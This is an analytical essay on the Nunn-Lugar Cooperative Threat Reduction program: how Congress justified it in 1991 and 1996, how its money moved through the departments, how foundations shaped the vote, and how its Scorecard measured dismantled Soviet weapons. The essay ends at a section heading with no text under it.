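# The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program and the Measurement of Averted Nuclear Catastrophe

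## What was the Nunn-Lugar program?

The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction program (CTR) is a U.S. Defense Department program that began in 1991 to help the Soviet Union, and then its successor states, secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The name "Nunn-Lugar" comes from the senators behind the law that created the program, Democrat Sam Nunn of Georgia and Republican Richard Lugar of Indiana. The Energy and State Departments later ran related programs, and many people call the whole effort "Nunn-Lugar", although CTR is strictly the Defense Department's part. By early 2012 Congress had given the three departments more than $13 billion for this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012).

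The program aimed to prevent catastrophes, such as someone stealing a warhead or building a bomb from smuggled plutonium. Evaluating it therefore requires estimating how much it did to prevent events that, as far as anyone knows, never happened.

### The arsenal in 1991

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. The coup failed within days, but the Soviet Union broke up over the following months, and it became unclear who would control its nuclear weapons.

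A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, and a delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to the target. Nikitin and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, count more than 11,000 Soviet warheads on nearly 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles, 940 submarine-launched missiles and 162 heavy bombers. These were strategic, or long-range, weapons. The Soviet military also had a large stock of shorter-range weapons, and U.S. officials had only a rough idea of the total. In December 1991, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney gave a "ballpark figure" of 25,000 to 30,000.

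In 1991, 3,429 Soviet strategic warheads, roughly three in ten of those deployed, were outside Russia, in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The CIA listed the warheads by location that September, and the list stayed secret for 25 years. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, included it in a collection of declassified documents, *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). If each republic had kept the warheads on its soil, four nuclear powers would have replaced the Soviet Union.

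The worry extended beyond finished weapons to fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb requires. The Soviet state had protected this material mainly by isolating the places and people that handled it and having the secret police watch everybody. In November 1994 the U.S. Embassy in Moscow reported "holes in the fence" at Russian nuclear facilities, which lacked the site-by-site protection usual in the United States. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2002) points out that the Soviet Union had also never set up a comprehensive system for controlling and accounting for its nuclear material. An employee could in principle have carried some out without the records showing a loss. Employees also had a motive to steal. In July 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister told President Boris Yeltsin that the staff of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70,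 the country's two weapons design centers, had not received that month's pay.

### What the law authorized

Nunn and Lugar attached their proposal to a bill about a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Senate backed it by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 12, 1991. The resulting law, the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991), contained no new money. It allowed the president to transfer up to $400 million from the Defense Department's existing fiscal 1992 funds, as long as the money did not come from anything essential to military readiness, such as training. A year later, Congress raised the ceiling to $800 million for fiscal 1992 and 1993 combined.

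The law begins with the dangers that Congress saw in the Soviet breakup. Nuclear weapons might end up divided among the republics in a way that was unsafe or destabilizing. Somebody might seize, steal, sell or use one. Weapons, components or know-how might leave Soviet territory and help other countries build arsenals. Against these dangers Congress authorized cooperation for three purposes:

- destroying nuclear, chemical and other weapons;
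- transporting, storing, disabling and safeguarding weapons in connection with their destruction;
- establishing verifiable safeguards against the spread of such weapons.

Some of these purposes are easier to check than others. Inspectors can count the wreckage of destroyed missiles, but they have nothing to count when a safeguard succeeds in preventing the spread of weapons.

Congress also required the president to certify, before any aid went to a recipient, that its government was committed to putting substantial resources of its own into dismantlement, forgoing military modernization beyond legitimate defense needs, and keeping the fissile material from destroyed weapons out of new ones. The recipient also had to help Americans verify the destruction, comply with arms control agreements, and respect human rights. The law provided for repayment in oil or minerals where the president thought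 it appropriate.

The reporting rules shaped what officials could later show. The president had to notify Congress 15 days before committing funds and report every quarter on the amounts spent, the accounts they came from, the agencies involved and the activities carried out. A catch-all clause covered any other information the president considered appropriate, but Congress did not specifically require reports on whether the dangers it had listed were shrinking.

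### From agreement to scrapped missile

For the weapons work, recipient governments got equipment and services instead of cash. According to Woolf, the United States first negotiated an umbrella agreement with each recipient, which settled the legal status of Americans working there, their immunities and the customs rules for incoming goods. The two governments then negotiated an agreement for each project that specified the amount of money and each side's rights and duties. After notifying Congress, the Pentagon set the money aside, signed contracts with American firms and paid them as the work went on, often over several years.

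In 1992 the Pentagon mostly bought equipment from the firms, such as cranes, cutting tools and vehicles, and handed it over, according to *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. Some of the first deliveries to Russia were Kevlar blankets, secure canisters and improved railcars to protect warheads on their way to storage. Later the Pentagon hired American contractors to help with the dismantling itself, and from 2001 five large firms ran most of the projects through teams of subcontractors. Soldiers of the successor states took the warheads off the missiles, and Russia stored the warheads or took them apart. American equipment and contractors helped dismantle the missiles, silos, submarines and bombers.

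The program's paperwork could be detailed. One Pentagon memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection covers $5,000 for the day in October 1996 when Ukraine dismantled an SS-19 missile and eliminated its silo. The money paid for lunch at $15 a head, dinner at $30 a head, and mementos.

The last step was an audit, since Pentagon contracting rules require recipients to let Americans confirm that the equipment works and is used for its intended purpose. Secrecy limited these audits. Much of the equipment for transporting warheads was at sensitive Russian Defense Ministry sites, and according to the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the U.S. government, it was moved to less sensitive places when the Pentagon's auditors came. Auditors there could confirm that the equipment existed and that Russia still had it, but they could not see it in everyday use.

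All of this took far longer than Congress had expected. In July 1992, GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) found no shortage of funds, but most of the first $400 million had not yet been assigned to specific projects. By the end of fiscal 1994, the authority to spend $329 million had lapsed before anyone committed the money. Woolf's figures for January 2002 add up to about $2.4 billion spent, a little over half of it on destruction and dismantlement. Congress had authorized about $4.4 billion by then, so treating the authorizations as a record of work done overstates the program's early pace.

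### Departments and money

At first, the Defense Department paid for nearly all of the program and borrowed experts from other departments. Starting in fiscal 1996, some projects and their budgets moved to the departments that had the expertise.

The Defense Department remained responsible for destroying missiles, launchers, submarines and bombers, securing warheads in transport and storage, and the work on chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department took over the material protection program, which helped Russia and other countries guard and account for fissile material. It also secured some warhead sites, looked for civilian work for nuclear scientists and helped Russia close its last plutonium-producing reactors. The State Department negotiated the umbrella agreements, managed American support for science centers in Moscow and Kiev that gave research grants to former weapons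 scientists, and helped governments control exports and borders. The Commerce Department had a small part in export controls.

The table shows how the balance shifted. The 1996 figures come from Woolf, the 2008 figures from *Funding for U.S. Efforts to Improve Controls Over Nuclear Weapons* (Wier and Bunn, 2007), and the 2012 figures from Nikitin and Woolf's budget tables.

| Fiscal year | Defense ($ millions) | Energy ($ millions) | State ($ millions) |
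|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 (authorized) | 1,600 | mostly from Defense funds | mostly from Defense funds |
| 1996 (approved) | 300 | 70 | 33 |
| 2008 (requested) | 359 | 786 | 155 |
| 2012 | 508 | 1,083 | 165 |

The rows mix requests with approved sums, and by 2008 all three departments were also working outside the former Soviet Union, so the table is only a guide to proportions. Congress authorized a total of $8.8 billion for CTR from fiscal 1992 through 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's yearly figures. The material protection program received about $6.4 billion between 1993 and 2014. Russia received over $4.9 billion in aid from all three departments in the first decade, according to the White House's *United States Government Nonproliferation/Threat Reduction Assistance to Russia* (2002).

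These sums are small by Pentagon standards. Wier and Bunn calculate that the 2008 request for threat reduction made up 0.06 percent of the Defense Department's request and 3.63 percent of the Energy Department's. They also note that the government did not consider these programs together at any stage of the yearly budget process, so nobody had to weigh spending on missile destruction against spending on guarding uranium. Newman and Bunn (2009), in *Funding for U.S. Efforts to Improve Controls Over Nuclear Weapons*, argue that secrecy, complacency, bureaucracy and worries about sovereignty held back most programs against nuclear terrorism more than tight budgets did.

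### The problem of measuring what did not happen

Part of the work had a clear endpoint. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons and required the elimination of many delivery vehicles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus joined it through the Lisbon Protocol of 1992 and promised to send all their warheads to Russia. Officials could so compare the number of silos blown up with the number the treaty required, and the Pentagon kept a running table of such results, called the Scorecard.

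In program evaluation, a destroyed silo is an output, something that a program directly produces. An outcome is the change in the world that the output is supposed to bring about, such as fewer thefts or a smaller chance of war. A program can produce an output without achieving the outcome. For example, the Pentagon bought 123 kilometers of perimeter fencing for Russian warhead storage sites. The Russian Defense Ministry said it would install the fencing itself but, according to the Congressional Research Service, made little progress. Judged by the amount of fencing delivered, the project would have counted as a success. Even installed fencing would have been only an output, because its purpose was to reduce the number of people getting through.

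To credit a program with an outcome, an evaluator needs a baseline, a measure of conditions before the program started. Baseline data on Russian nuclear security were poor. Russia had no complete accounts of its fissile material and was reluctant to tell the Americans even how many warhead storage sites needed work. The evaluator also needs some idea of the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the program. Drug trials use patients who get a placebo for this, but Nunn-Lugar had no comparison group because there was only one Soviet Union.

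In December 1991, Cheney said on television that if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their 25,000 or more weapons, as many as 250 could still escape them. The National Security Archive treats this as a prediction, observes that no warhead leaked, and gives much of the credit to Nunn-Lugar. But Cheney was assuming a failure rate of one percent and had no evidence that it would be one percent rather than zero. A CIA assessment in the Archive's own collection, from September 1991, before the program existed, judged the protection of the strategic weapons to be generally adequate unless a major crisis came, such as a countrywide civil war. No such war came. Perhaps the existing guards would have kept every warhead safe without American aid, or perhaps the aid helped them through years of unpaid wages that the CIA had not foreseen. Either explanation is consistent with no warheads being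 lost, so the absence of losses is not enough to determine how much the program achieved.

A clean record for warheads does not extend to the nuclear material inside them. Press reports in the early 1990s described Russian nuclear material appearing on the black market in Western Europe. Where inventory records are incomplete, thefts may go unnoticed, so a lack of reported thefts is weaker evidence that none occurred.

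### Timeline

- **1991:** The August coup fails. Congress passes the Nunn-Lugar law in November, and the Soviet Union dissolves in December.
- **1992:** Russia and the United States sign their umbrella agreement. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sign the Lisbon Protocol.
- **1996:** Energy and State take over projects from the Pentagon. The last strategic warheads outside Russia return there.
- **2004:** CTR money goes outside the former Soviet Union for the first time, to destroy chemical weapons in Albania.
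- **2005:** Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, meeting in Bratislava, agree to speed up security work at Russian nuclear sites.
- **2013:** The umbrella agreement with Russia expires in June. Joint work on missiles and warheads ends, while work on nuclear materials continues under a narrower agreement.
- **2014:** Russia annexes Crimea. In December U.S. Congress repeals the program and funding sections of the 1991 law, though CTR itself carries on in other countries.
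- **2015:** Cooperation with Russia has "nearly stopped", in the words of a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

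## How was the program justified to Congress?

The Senate approved the Nunn-Lugar amendment on November 25, 1991, twelve days after Nunn had withdrawn a larger plan for lack of support. The program had no results yet, so its supporters argued from forecasts about what might happen to the Soviet arsenal and what American money could do about it.

### The plan that failed

Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, met the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Moscow shortly after the August coup and came home convinced that the United States should help the Soviet government keep control of its nuclear weapons. Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had separately proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. In early November, while negotiators from the two chambers were reconciling their versions of the annual defense bill, the two chairmen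 merged their ideas and added them to the bill. The package would have spent $1 billion of Pentagon money on humanitarian aid, the dismantling of nuclear and chemical weapons, the conversion of arms factories to civilian work, the cleanup of military sites, and housing and training for discharged officers of the Soviet missile forces.

Nunn withdrew the package on November 13, after about a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*. Conservative Republicans had started the attack, but Nunn's fellow Democrats were also uneasy. Harris Wofford, a Democrat, had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing needs at home, and Democratic leaders were accusing President Bush of neglecting those needs. Nunn and Aspin pleaded with the administration for a statement of support, but it repeated only that it had "no objection" to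 having the discretion to spend the money.

Nunn told the Senate that colleagues in both parties agreed with him about the danger but said their constituents wanted them to look after Americans for a change. He planned to reintroduce the proposal as a separate bill early in 1992 and worried that election-year politics would defeat it.

### What changed in twelve days

Soviet officials were already asking for help. Benjamin Soskis's literature review on the law's origins, *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), lists four visitors to Washington between late October and November 15: Aleksandr Yakovlev, a senior adviser to Gorbachev; Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy; and the defense analysts Sergey Rogov and Andrey Kokoshin. Around October 24, Mikhailov told a group of senators who followed arms control that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its warheads.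 He also visited Lugar in mid-November.

On November 19, David Hamburg, president of a foundation called the Carnegie Corporation of New York, brought Nunn and Lugar together with three scholars: Ashton Carter of Harvard, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution. Carter presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study he and his Harvard colleagues had just finished. The study examined how the Soviet Union controlled its nuclear weapons and how that control might fail in a revolution, a secession or general chaos. Locks and codes depend on the people and institutions that operate them, so Carter did not expect the system to stay reliable while the society around it collapsed. The study recommended an American assistance program. After the meeting, Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides, Robert Bell, Ken Myers and Richard Combs, to draft a bill.

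Two days later, Carter repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast, and Harvard released the study. Carter told reporters that the Soviets could dismantle about 2,000 weapons a year without American technical help, so it would take them seven years to destroy the 15,000 they wanted to eliminate. "We just don't have that kind of time," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*.

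The senators' new proposal differed from the old one in several ways.

| | Nunn-Aspin plan | Nunn-Lugar amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 billion | up to $500 million |
| Purposes | weapons destruction, humanitarian aid, factory conversion, cleanup, help for officers | destroying, moving, storing and safeguarding weapons |
| Sponsors | two Democrats | a Democrat and a Republican, with the Senate Republican leader, Bob Dole, among the cosponsors |
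| Attached to | the annual defense bill | a bill on conventional forces in Europe |
| White House | "no objection" | no opposition, no endorsement |

Food and medicine went into a separate amendment, which allowed the president to use military aircraft for emergency deliveries. Without the humanitarian aid, supporters could present the rest as a national security measure. Lugar, Nunn and almost everyone who spoke for the amendment insisted that it was not foreign aid. The version that became law had a lower ceiling of $400 million.

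The White House's position hardly changed between the two attempts. After the breakfast, a spokesman said the administration needed no additional authority or aid for the Soviets that year. On the day of the vote, Nunn could report only that officials did not oppose the amendment, and he guessed that a resounding majority would persuade them to support it.

### The argument on the Senate floor

The speeches in the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) add up to an argument with five premises:

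1. The Soviet Union has a huge stock of nuclear weapons and wants to destroy much of it.
2. Soviet control over the weapons is weakening.
3. The escape of even a few weapons could lead to a catastrophe.
4. Helping to destroy them would cost very little compared with the defense budget.
5. The opportunity to help could soon close.

Senators had good evidence for the size of the Soviet nuclear stockpile. Joseph Biden of Delaware, who was managing the bill, put it at some 27,000 weapons. David Boren of Oklahoma, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said 30,000, of which at least 12,000 could reach the United States. The argument for the program did not depend on which estimate was right. Soviet officials gave the figure of about 15,000 weapons to be destroyed. This was consistent with Gorbachev's public pledges to destroy all nuclear artillery shells and mines, the warheads of short-range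 missiles, and 1,000 more strategic weapons than START I required.

To argue that Soviet control over nuclear weapons was weakening, the program's supporters relied on expert judgment, testimony and analogy. Nunn cited the Harvard study. Boren said that the intelligence agencies had given his committee "significant warnings" about instability and the spread of weapons, but he could not discuss the details in public, so his listeners had to take the warnings on trust. He also passed on warnings from Soviet visitors and two American ambassadors that food shortages might bring down the government that winter. Nunn and John Chafee of Rhode Island compared the Soviet Union to Yugoslavia, where a civil war had begun that year, and Nunn asked the Senate to imagine Yugoslavia with thousands of nuclear weapons.

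Most of this evidence concerned the society around the weapons. It made a failure of custody more plausible, but no one described a case in which a nuclear weapon's guards had failed. The CIA's fairly reassuring September assessment covered the strategic weapons. Lugar was more worried about the shorter-range ones, which were more numerous and more widely scattered among the republics, so his fears and the assessment could both have been right.

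Senators described scenarios that could lead to catastrophe. Robert Byrd of West Virginia spoke of black-market sales to terrorists, followed by blackmail. Biden was sure that Iraq and Libya would gladly pay to transport some of the warheads. For a nuclear explosion in a city to follow, a warhead had to leave its depot, reach a buyer and still be usable. This chain of events lacked evidence, and no senator estimated the probability of any step.

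Biden read out a statement by the Soviet Defense Ministry, which was the closest anyone came to evidence of theft. In it, the ministry complained that people in some areas had stolen "military equipment and property of army units", but it did not mention nuclear weapons. Nunn feared future reports of nuclear scientists going to Libya, material going to North Korea and shipments intercepted on their way to Iraq, and he wanted Congress to act before such reports came. No senator could cite a theft that the program had prevented, because it had not yet spent any money, but later supporters had much the same difficulty even after the spending began.

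The cost was the easiest premise to check. Biden said the amendment would use one-sixth of 1 percent of the defense budget, which is about right for $500 million out of $291 billion. Nunn compared it with the $4 billion the Pentagon was spending on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to shoot down missiles in flight. He called his amendment "SDI up close" because it would destroy weapons with a hammer instead of an interceptor. He also recalled a television commercial in which a mechanic holds up a new oil filter and the bill for an engine overhaul, and tells drivers they can pay now or pay later.

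These comparisons show that the program was affordable, but not whether it was good value. Biden said that the program, if it succeeded, would be "the most cost-effective national security expenditure in American history". To know that, he would have needed an estimate of how much danger the money would remove, and nobody had made one. Several senators also expected the program to pay for itself through smaller defense budgets, a hope that was reasonable in 1991 but unproven.

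The argument that the opportunity was closing drew on Soviet requests for help, which were real and which many senators had heard in person. Estimates of how slowly the Soviets would work on their own varied widely. Biden cited a Gorbachev aide who had said that dismantling the whole arsenal would take 40 years, or fewer than 700 weapons a year, about a third of Carter's rate. The political deadline was just as uncertain. Ukraine was to vote on independence on December 1. Paul Sarbanes of Maryland recalled the August coup and warned that hard-liners might return to power before the weapons were dismantled. Congress was also about to go home for the year, and Nunn doubted that the United States could do in February or March what it could do in the next four to eight weeks.

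He was right that the Soviet Union had little time left, since it dissolved in December. But the opportunity remained, because Russia and the other new governments kept cooperating. The Pentagon took far longer than eight weeks to use the money.

### The case against

Objections about needs at home had defeated the first plan, and on November 25 supporters spent much of their time answering them in advance. Byrd, who had voted against most foreign aid for years, assured his West Virginia constituents that this program was different and said he hoped it would eventually free defense money for infrastructure. Dole thought critics had treated Bush unfairly for helping people overseas, and he wanted a large vote in favor so that nobody could attack the president for spending the money.

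Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, made the main case against the amendment. He shared its goal but doubted it would work. He argued that because money is fungible, American payments for dismantling old weapons would relieve the Soviets of a cost they had already agreed to bear. Intelligence reports showed that the Soviets were still modernizing their strategic forces, so American taxpayers might end up subsidizing weapons aimed at themselves.

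Nunn agreed that the modernization was continuing, but he expected a very large cutback by spring because the republics were cutting off the money. Biden added that Soviet arms production had already fallen. Lugar conceded that the Soviets might eventually destroy the weapons at their own expense, but argued that the United States would benefit if they did so sooner.

Wallop also questioned Soviet good faith. The president's February 1991 report on arms control had found the Soviet Union in violation of two treaties, one limiting missile defenses and the other banning biological weapons. Wallop said that democracies tend to overlook such violations whenever they want to do other business with the violator. Nunn hoped that the president would weigh the violations carefully, but he also saw a use for the program, because a republic that discovered an illegal biological weapons plant on its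 soil might want American help to get rid of it.

Biden argued that if a man were pointing a gun at your head and did not know how to unload it, you would show him how, even if he had broken a promise to get rid of the dynamite in his garage and might come back the next day with a new weapon. This analogy is a good reply to the suggestion that the Soviets did not deserve help. It works less well against Wallop's worry about subsidies, because helping the man unload his gun does not free up money for him to buy the next one.

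The amendment passed by 86 votes to 8, with all eight votes against it coming from Republicans.

### What the president had to certify

The six conditions on recipients, which included investing in dismantlement themselves and respecting human rights, were partly a response to doubts like Wallop's. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, one of the most conservative senators and an original cosponsor, had suggested the condition that recipients help Americans verify the destruction.

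The president had only to certify that a government was "committed to" the conditions, not that it had already met them. Wallop asked who would decide what counted as a "substantial" investment or a "legitimate" defense requirement, and Lugar and Nunn replied that the president would. Pressed for a definition of "substantial", Nunn offered "large" as a synonym and said he expected significant cuts in Soviet arms production, but he gave no threshold. Wallop complained that such words would be interpreted to suit political convenience. He did get one change. The draft ruled out modernization programs "designed to replace" destroyed weapons, and Nunn rewrote it during the debate to make giving up replacements a separate commitment.

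Biden, by contrast, objected to having conditions and would have dropped them altogether. He saw no sense in passing up a chance to dismantle Soviet warheads because of human rights or treaty violations. Nunn valued the flexibility the conditions gave the president, who could judge each republic separately and send help to Ukraine or Kazakhstan even if Moscow did not qualify.

The certifications concerned a government's intentions before the work began, so a president could truthfully certify all six without knowing whether any warhead was safer than before. The verification condition was a better source of information about the program's effects because, as Lugar pointed out, it would let Americans watch the destruction in person. But it applied only to weapons that the recipient destroyed, and did not cover the larger number of weapons and the tons of material that would remain in storage.

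### The argument in 1996

Perry, one of the scholars at Hamburg's meeting, became secretary of defense in 1994 and liked to describe the program as "defense by other means". Nunn had made the same point in 1991 when he called his amendment self-defense. The dangers that supporters described changed with events. By the summer of 1996, the last strategic warheads outside Russia had been returned or were on their way, which ended the fear that four nuclear powers would replace one. Meanwhile, European police had seized small amounts of smuggled plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

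In June 1996, Nunn and Lugar joined Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, in proposing an expansion of the program. Their amendment added money for securing weapons and material in the former Soviet Union and strengthened customs controls there and at American borders. In case those measures failed, it also paid to train and equip local officials in the United States for a nuclear, chemical or biological attack. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996) contains part of the debate.

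Nunn relied heavily on *The Nuclear Black Market*, a new report from a group chaired by William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA. The group considered the theft of nuclear weapons or material from the former Soviet Union the most serious national security threat facing the United States. It wanted to concentrate on protecting material at its source because there would be few chances to detect or intercept it once it left the site, a practical reason to spend money on Russian facilities first. However, the passages Nunn read to the Senate include no count of thefts or estimate of how many the program had stopped.

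Terrorism had also become central to the argument. Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania cited the cult that had released poison gas in the Tokyo subway and injured more than 5,500 passengers. The attack showed that a private group would use such a weapon if it could, but it was weaker evidence that Russian stockpiles needed guarding, because the cult had made its own gas.

Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas told the Senate that the program had been successful and that the chance of a weapon of mass destruction going off on American soil had grown substantially since the Cold War. Both could be true if the danger would have grown even more without the program, but Kassebaum offered no evidence that it would have.

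John Glenn of Ohio supported the amendment and called the spending a sound investment, but he was more skeptical than his colleagues of the story about Russia's "loose nukes". He said such talk made for great speeches but oversimplified a global problem. Since 1982, government auditors had repeatedly found that the United States could not reliably track the nuclear material it had exported. Glenn also objected that the amendment encouraged Russia to put plutonium to civilian use, which he feared would promote trade in a material that nobody could track.

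He had also asked the Justice Department about a 1955 law that offers rewards for information on smuggled nuclear material. The department replied that the FBI knew of no reward ever being paid, and that "the opportunity to do so has not arisen". The lack of payments could mean that there was little smuggling for informants to report to the FBI, or that people who knew about it kept quiet.

Outside Congress, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that aid was no longer urgently needed and that the program had done relatively little. The absence of a nuclear disaster could not settle the dispute.

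### Did the foundations cause the vote?

The foundations behind the Harvard study have an interest in this history because the law may be one of the best investments philanthropy has made. Soskis wrote his review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that commissions research on what past donors achieved. Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists his work as a literature review, separate from Paul Rubinson's full case study of philanthropy and nuclear threat reduction. Soskis used participants' recollections, reports by the foundations, a National Defense University case study and a 2010 dissertation by Sara Kutchesfahani, who had interviewed people involved.

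Foundations had been paying for relevant work for years. In 1983 Carnegie started a program on avoiding nuclear war that funded research and contacts between American and Soviet experts. In 1989 the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation gave Brookings $5 million over five years, some of which went to developing the idea of "cooperative security", in which former enemies would reduce nuclear dangers together. Carnegie also funded the task force that produced *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, and its president introduced the study to Nunn and Lugar.

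Soskis concludes that the Harvard study probably played a major role, mainly because of the contrast between the two attempts in November. Congress rejected the Nunn-Aspin plan, which he describes as a kind of scientific "control", then passed a proposal with many of the same provisions after the senators encountered the study. He thinks Nunn might still have passed a similar law without the study, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast".

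The comparison is suggestive but poorly controlled, because several things changed at once. The second proposal cost half as much, left out the humanitarian aid and had a Republican sponsor, any of which could have won votes. Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against Nunn-Aspin changed their votes, but the newspaper account describes Nunn withdrawing the plan and mentions no vote on it. Only 16 senators came to the breakfast, so most of the 86 who voted yes did not hear Carter's briefing there, although those who did may have persuaded others.

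Soskis left open how much of the Harvard research ended up in the law, and the debate helps answer that question. Nunn read out the study's key conclusion, a list of three dangers posed by the Soviet breakup. The findings at the start of the amendment list the same three dangers in nearly the same words. Carter also helped with the drafting, so the study's influence on the text is clear.

The Harvard study's influence on the votes is less clear. According to the Congressional Record, Nunn was the only speaker on the amendment to cite it by name. Ted Stevens of Alaska said that visiting Soviet scientists had made "a very, very compelling case", and Boren cited intelligence briefings, Soviet visitors and American ambassadors. Some senators may have been influenced by Carter's argument without mentioning the study.

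Nunn's own interest is one rival explanation, since he had proposed a program before he heard Carter's briefing. His aide Combs recalled that the study reinforced a conviction Nunn already held. Kutchesfahani gives more weight to the Soviet visitors, and Lugar also suggested in 1999 that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the effort. Their appeals surely helped, but they do not fully explain the turnaround, because Mikhailov had addressed senators about three weeks before the first plan collapsed.

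Vote trading probably also played a part. Carter and Perry later wrote that the support Nunn and Lugar gathered at the breakfast was not "all of it motivated strictly by the problem at hand", and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining. Their book also dates the Senate vote to November 28, three days after it took place, which is a small reason for caution about a history based largely on participants' memories.

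Funders have generally claimed more than Soskis does. The MacArthur Foundation says that evidence from studies it supported helped generate the will and the votes to pass the bill. In *Seven Philanthropic Wins*, an article on why Open Philanthropy named an office room after Nunn-Lugar, Budiman (2024) writes that the two foundations "largely aided" both the law's inception and its success. The evidence that they aided its inception is fairly good. Showing that they aided its success would also require evidence of what the program achieved over the following decades, which accounts of the vote don't include.

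The best-supported claim is that the foundations helped Congress act sooner. Soskis suggests that the time gained might have determined whether nuclear material was secured. But spending started slowly, so a law passed in the spring of 1992 might have delivered equipment almost as soon as the actual law did. Still, the early vote let American officials offer help to the new governments from their first weeks in power, and Nunn, who knew the Senate well, was not at all sure that a bill would survive the election year.

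## What did the program count?

In 1991 the program's supporters had only forecasts, but two decades later they had a one-page table of results, the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard*. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that ran CTR, compiled it, and Senator Lugar published it on his website and in his press releases. The last edition (2013) gives figures up to May 31, 2013.

| Item | Amount around 1994 | Reduced or completed | 2018 target | Percent of target | Percent of 1994 amount |
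|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82.2 | 57.3 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 | 76.4 | 59.9 |
| Mobile missile launchers destroyed | 442 | 197 | 359 | 54.9 | 44.6 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 | 100 | 66.5 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles destroyed | 906 | 906 | 906 | 100 | 100 |
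| Launchers on submarines eliminated | 728 | 492 | 612 | 80.4 | 67.6 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 | 92.9 | 74.3 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Nuclear test tunnels sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 | 100 | 100 |
| Warhead train shipments | – | 616 | 829 | 74.3 | – |
| Warhead storage sites upgraded | – | 24 | 24 | 100 | – |
| Biological laboratories secured | – | 47 | 82 | 58.5 | – |
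| Chemical agent destroyed (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,127.8 | 5,476.6 | 75.4 | 10.3 |

The last column, which is not in the original, divides the reductions by the 1994 amounts. In most rows the result is well below the agency's percentage, because the agency measured progress against its own targets. The agency's figure for bombers is 100 percent, although 78 of the 233 bombers were never on the list for elimination. The gap is widest for chemical weapons, where the program had met three quarters of its target by destroying a tenth of the declared stock.

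The starting amounts are less reliable than they look. An October 2012 copy of the table, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Nunn-Lugar Vision*, labels that column "Soviet declared amounts", so the figures apparently came from the owners of the weapons. The Scorecard begins with 13,300 warheads, while Nikitin and Woolf count a little over 11,000 deployed in 1991. The program's 7,616 warheads are 57 percent of the Scorecard's total but would be 69 percent of the smaller one.

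### How a missile got onto the table

The United States and Russia shared the work of eliminating weapons, and the division of labor changed over time. A 2006 review by the White House budget office, *Detailed Information on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Assessment*, describes how the Pentagon saved an American contractor's overhead by contracting directly with Russian partners to eliminate liquid-fueled missiles. From 2003 Russia also took over tasks the program had paid for, such as scrapping the bows, sterns and sails of missile submarines. The Scorecard counted each submarine as one, regardless of which country had paid for which part of the work.

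The Pentagon posted managers at its larger projects, and they could suspend American participation if the recipient failed to finish a critical step. Contractors sent weekly and monthly reports. Auditors checked five times in five years whether recipients were using the aid as intended, and Congress required an annual account of all these checks. GAO reviewed one such account in 2005, in *FY 2006 Annual Report on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. It found the sections on these checks generally accurate and complete, but the Pentagon had left out a legally required description of the equipment's location and condition.

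An audit of a crane can confirm that it is in use, but the United States had better evidence about the missiles and silos themselves, because START I set detailed rules for eliminating them. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes those rules as far more demanding than the ones in New START, the 2010 agreement that later replaced them. The two sides exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their launchers, notified each other of changes, and checked the declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. A silo is a concrete shaft at a known location, so Russia would have found it hard to fake the destruction of one or to rebuild it unnoticed. The missile and silo rows are therefore probably the most reliable in the table, and their reliability has little to do with how well the Pentagon ran its aid program.

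### What "deactivated" meant

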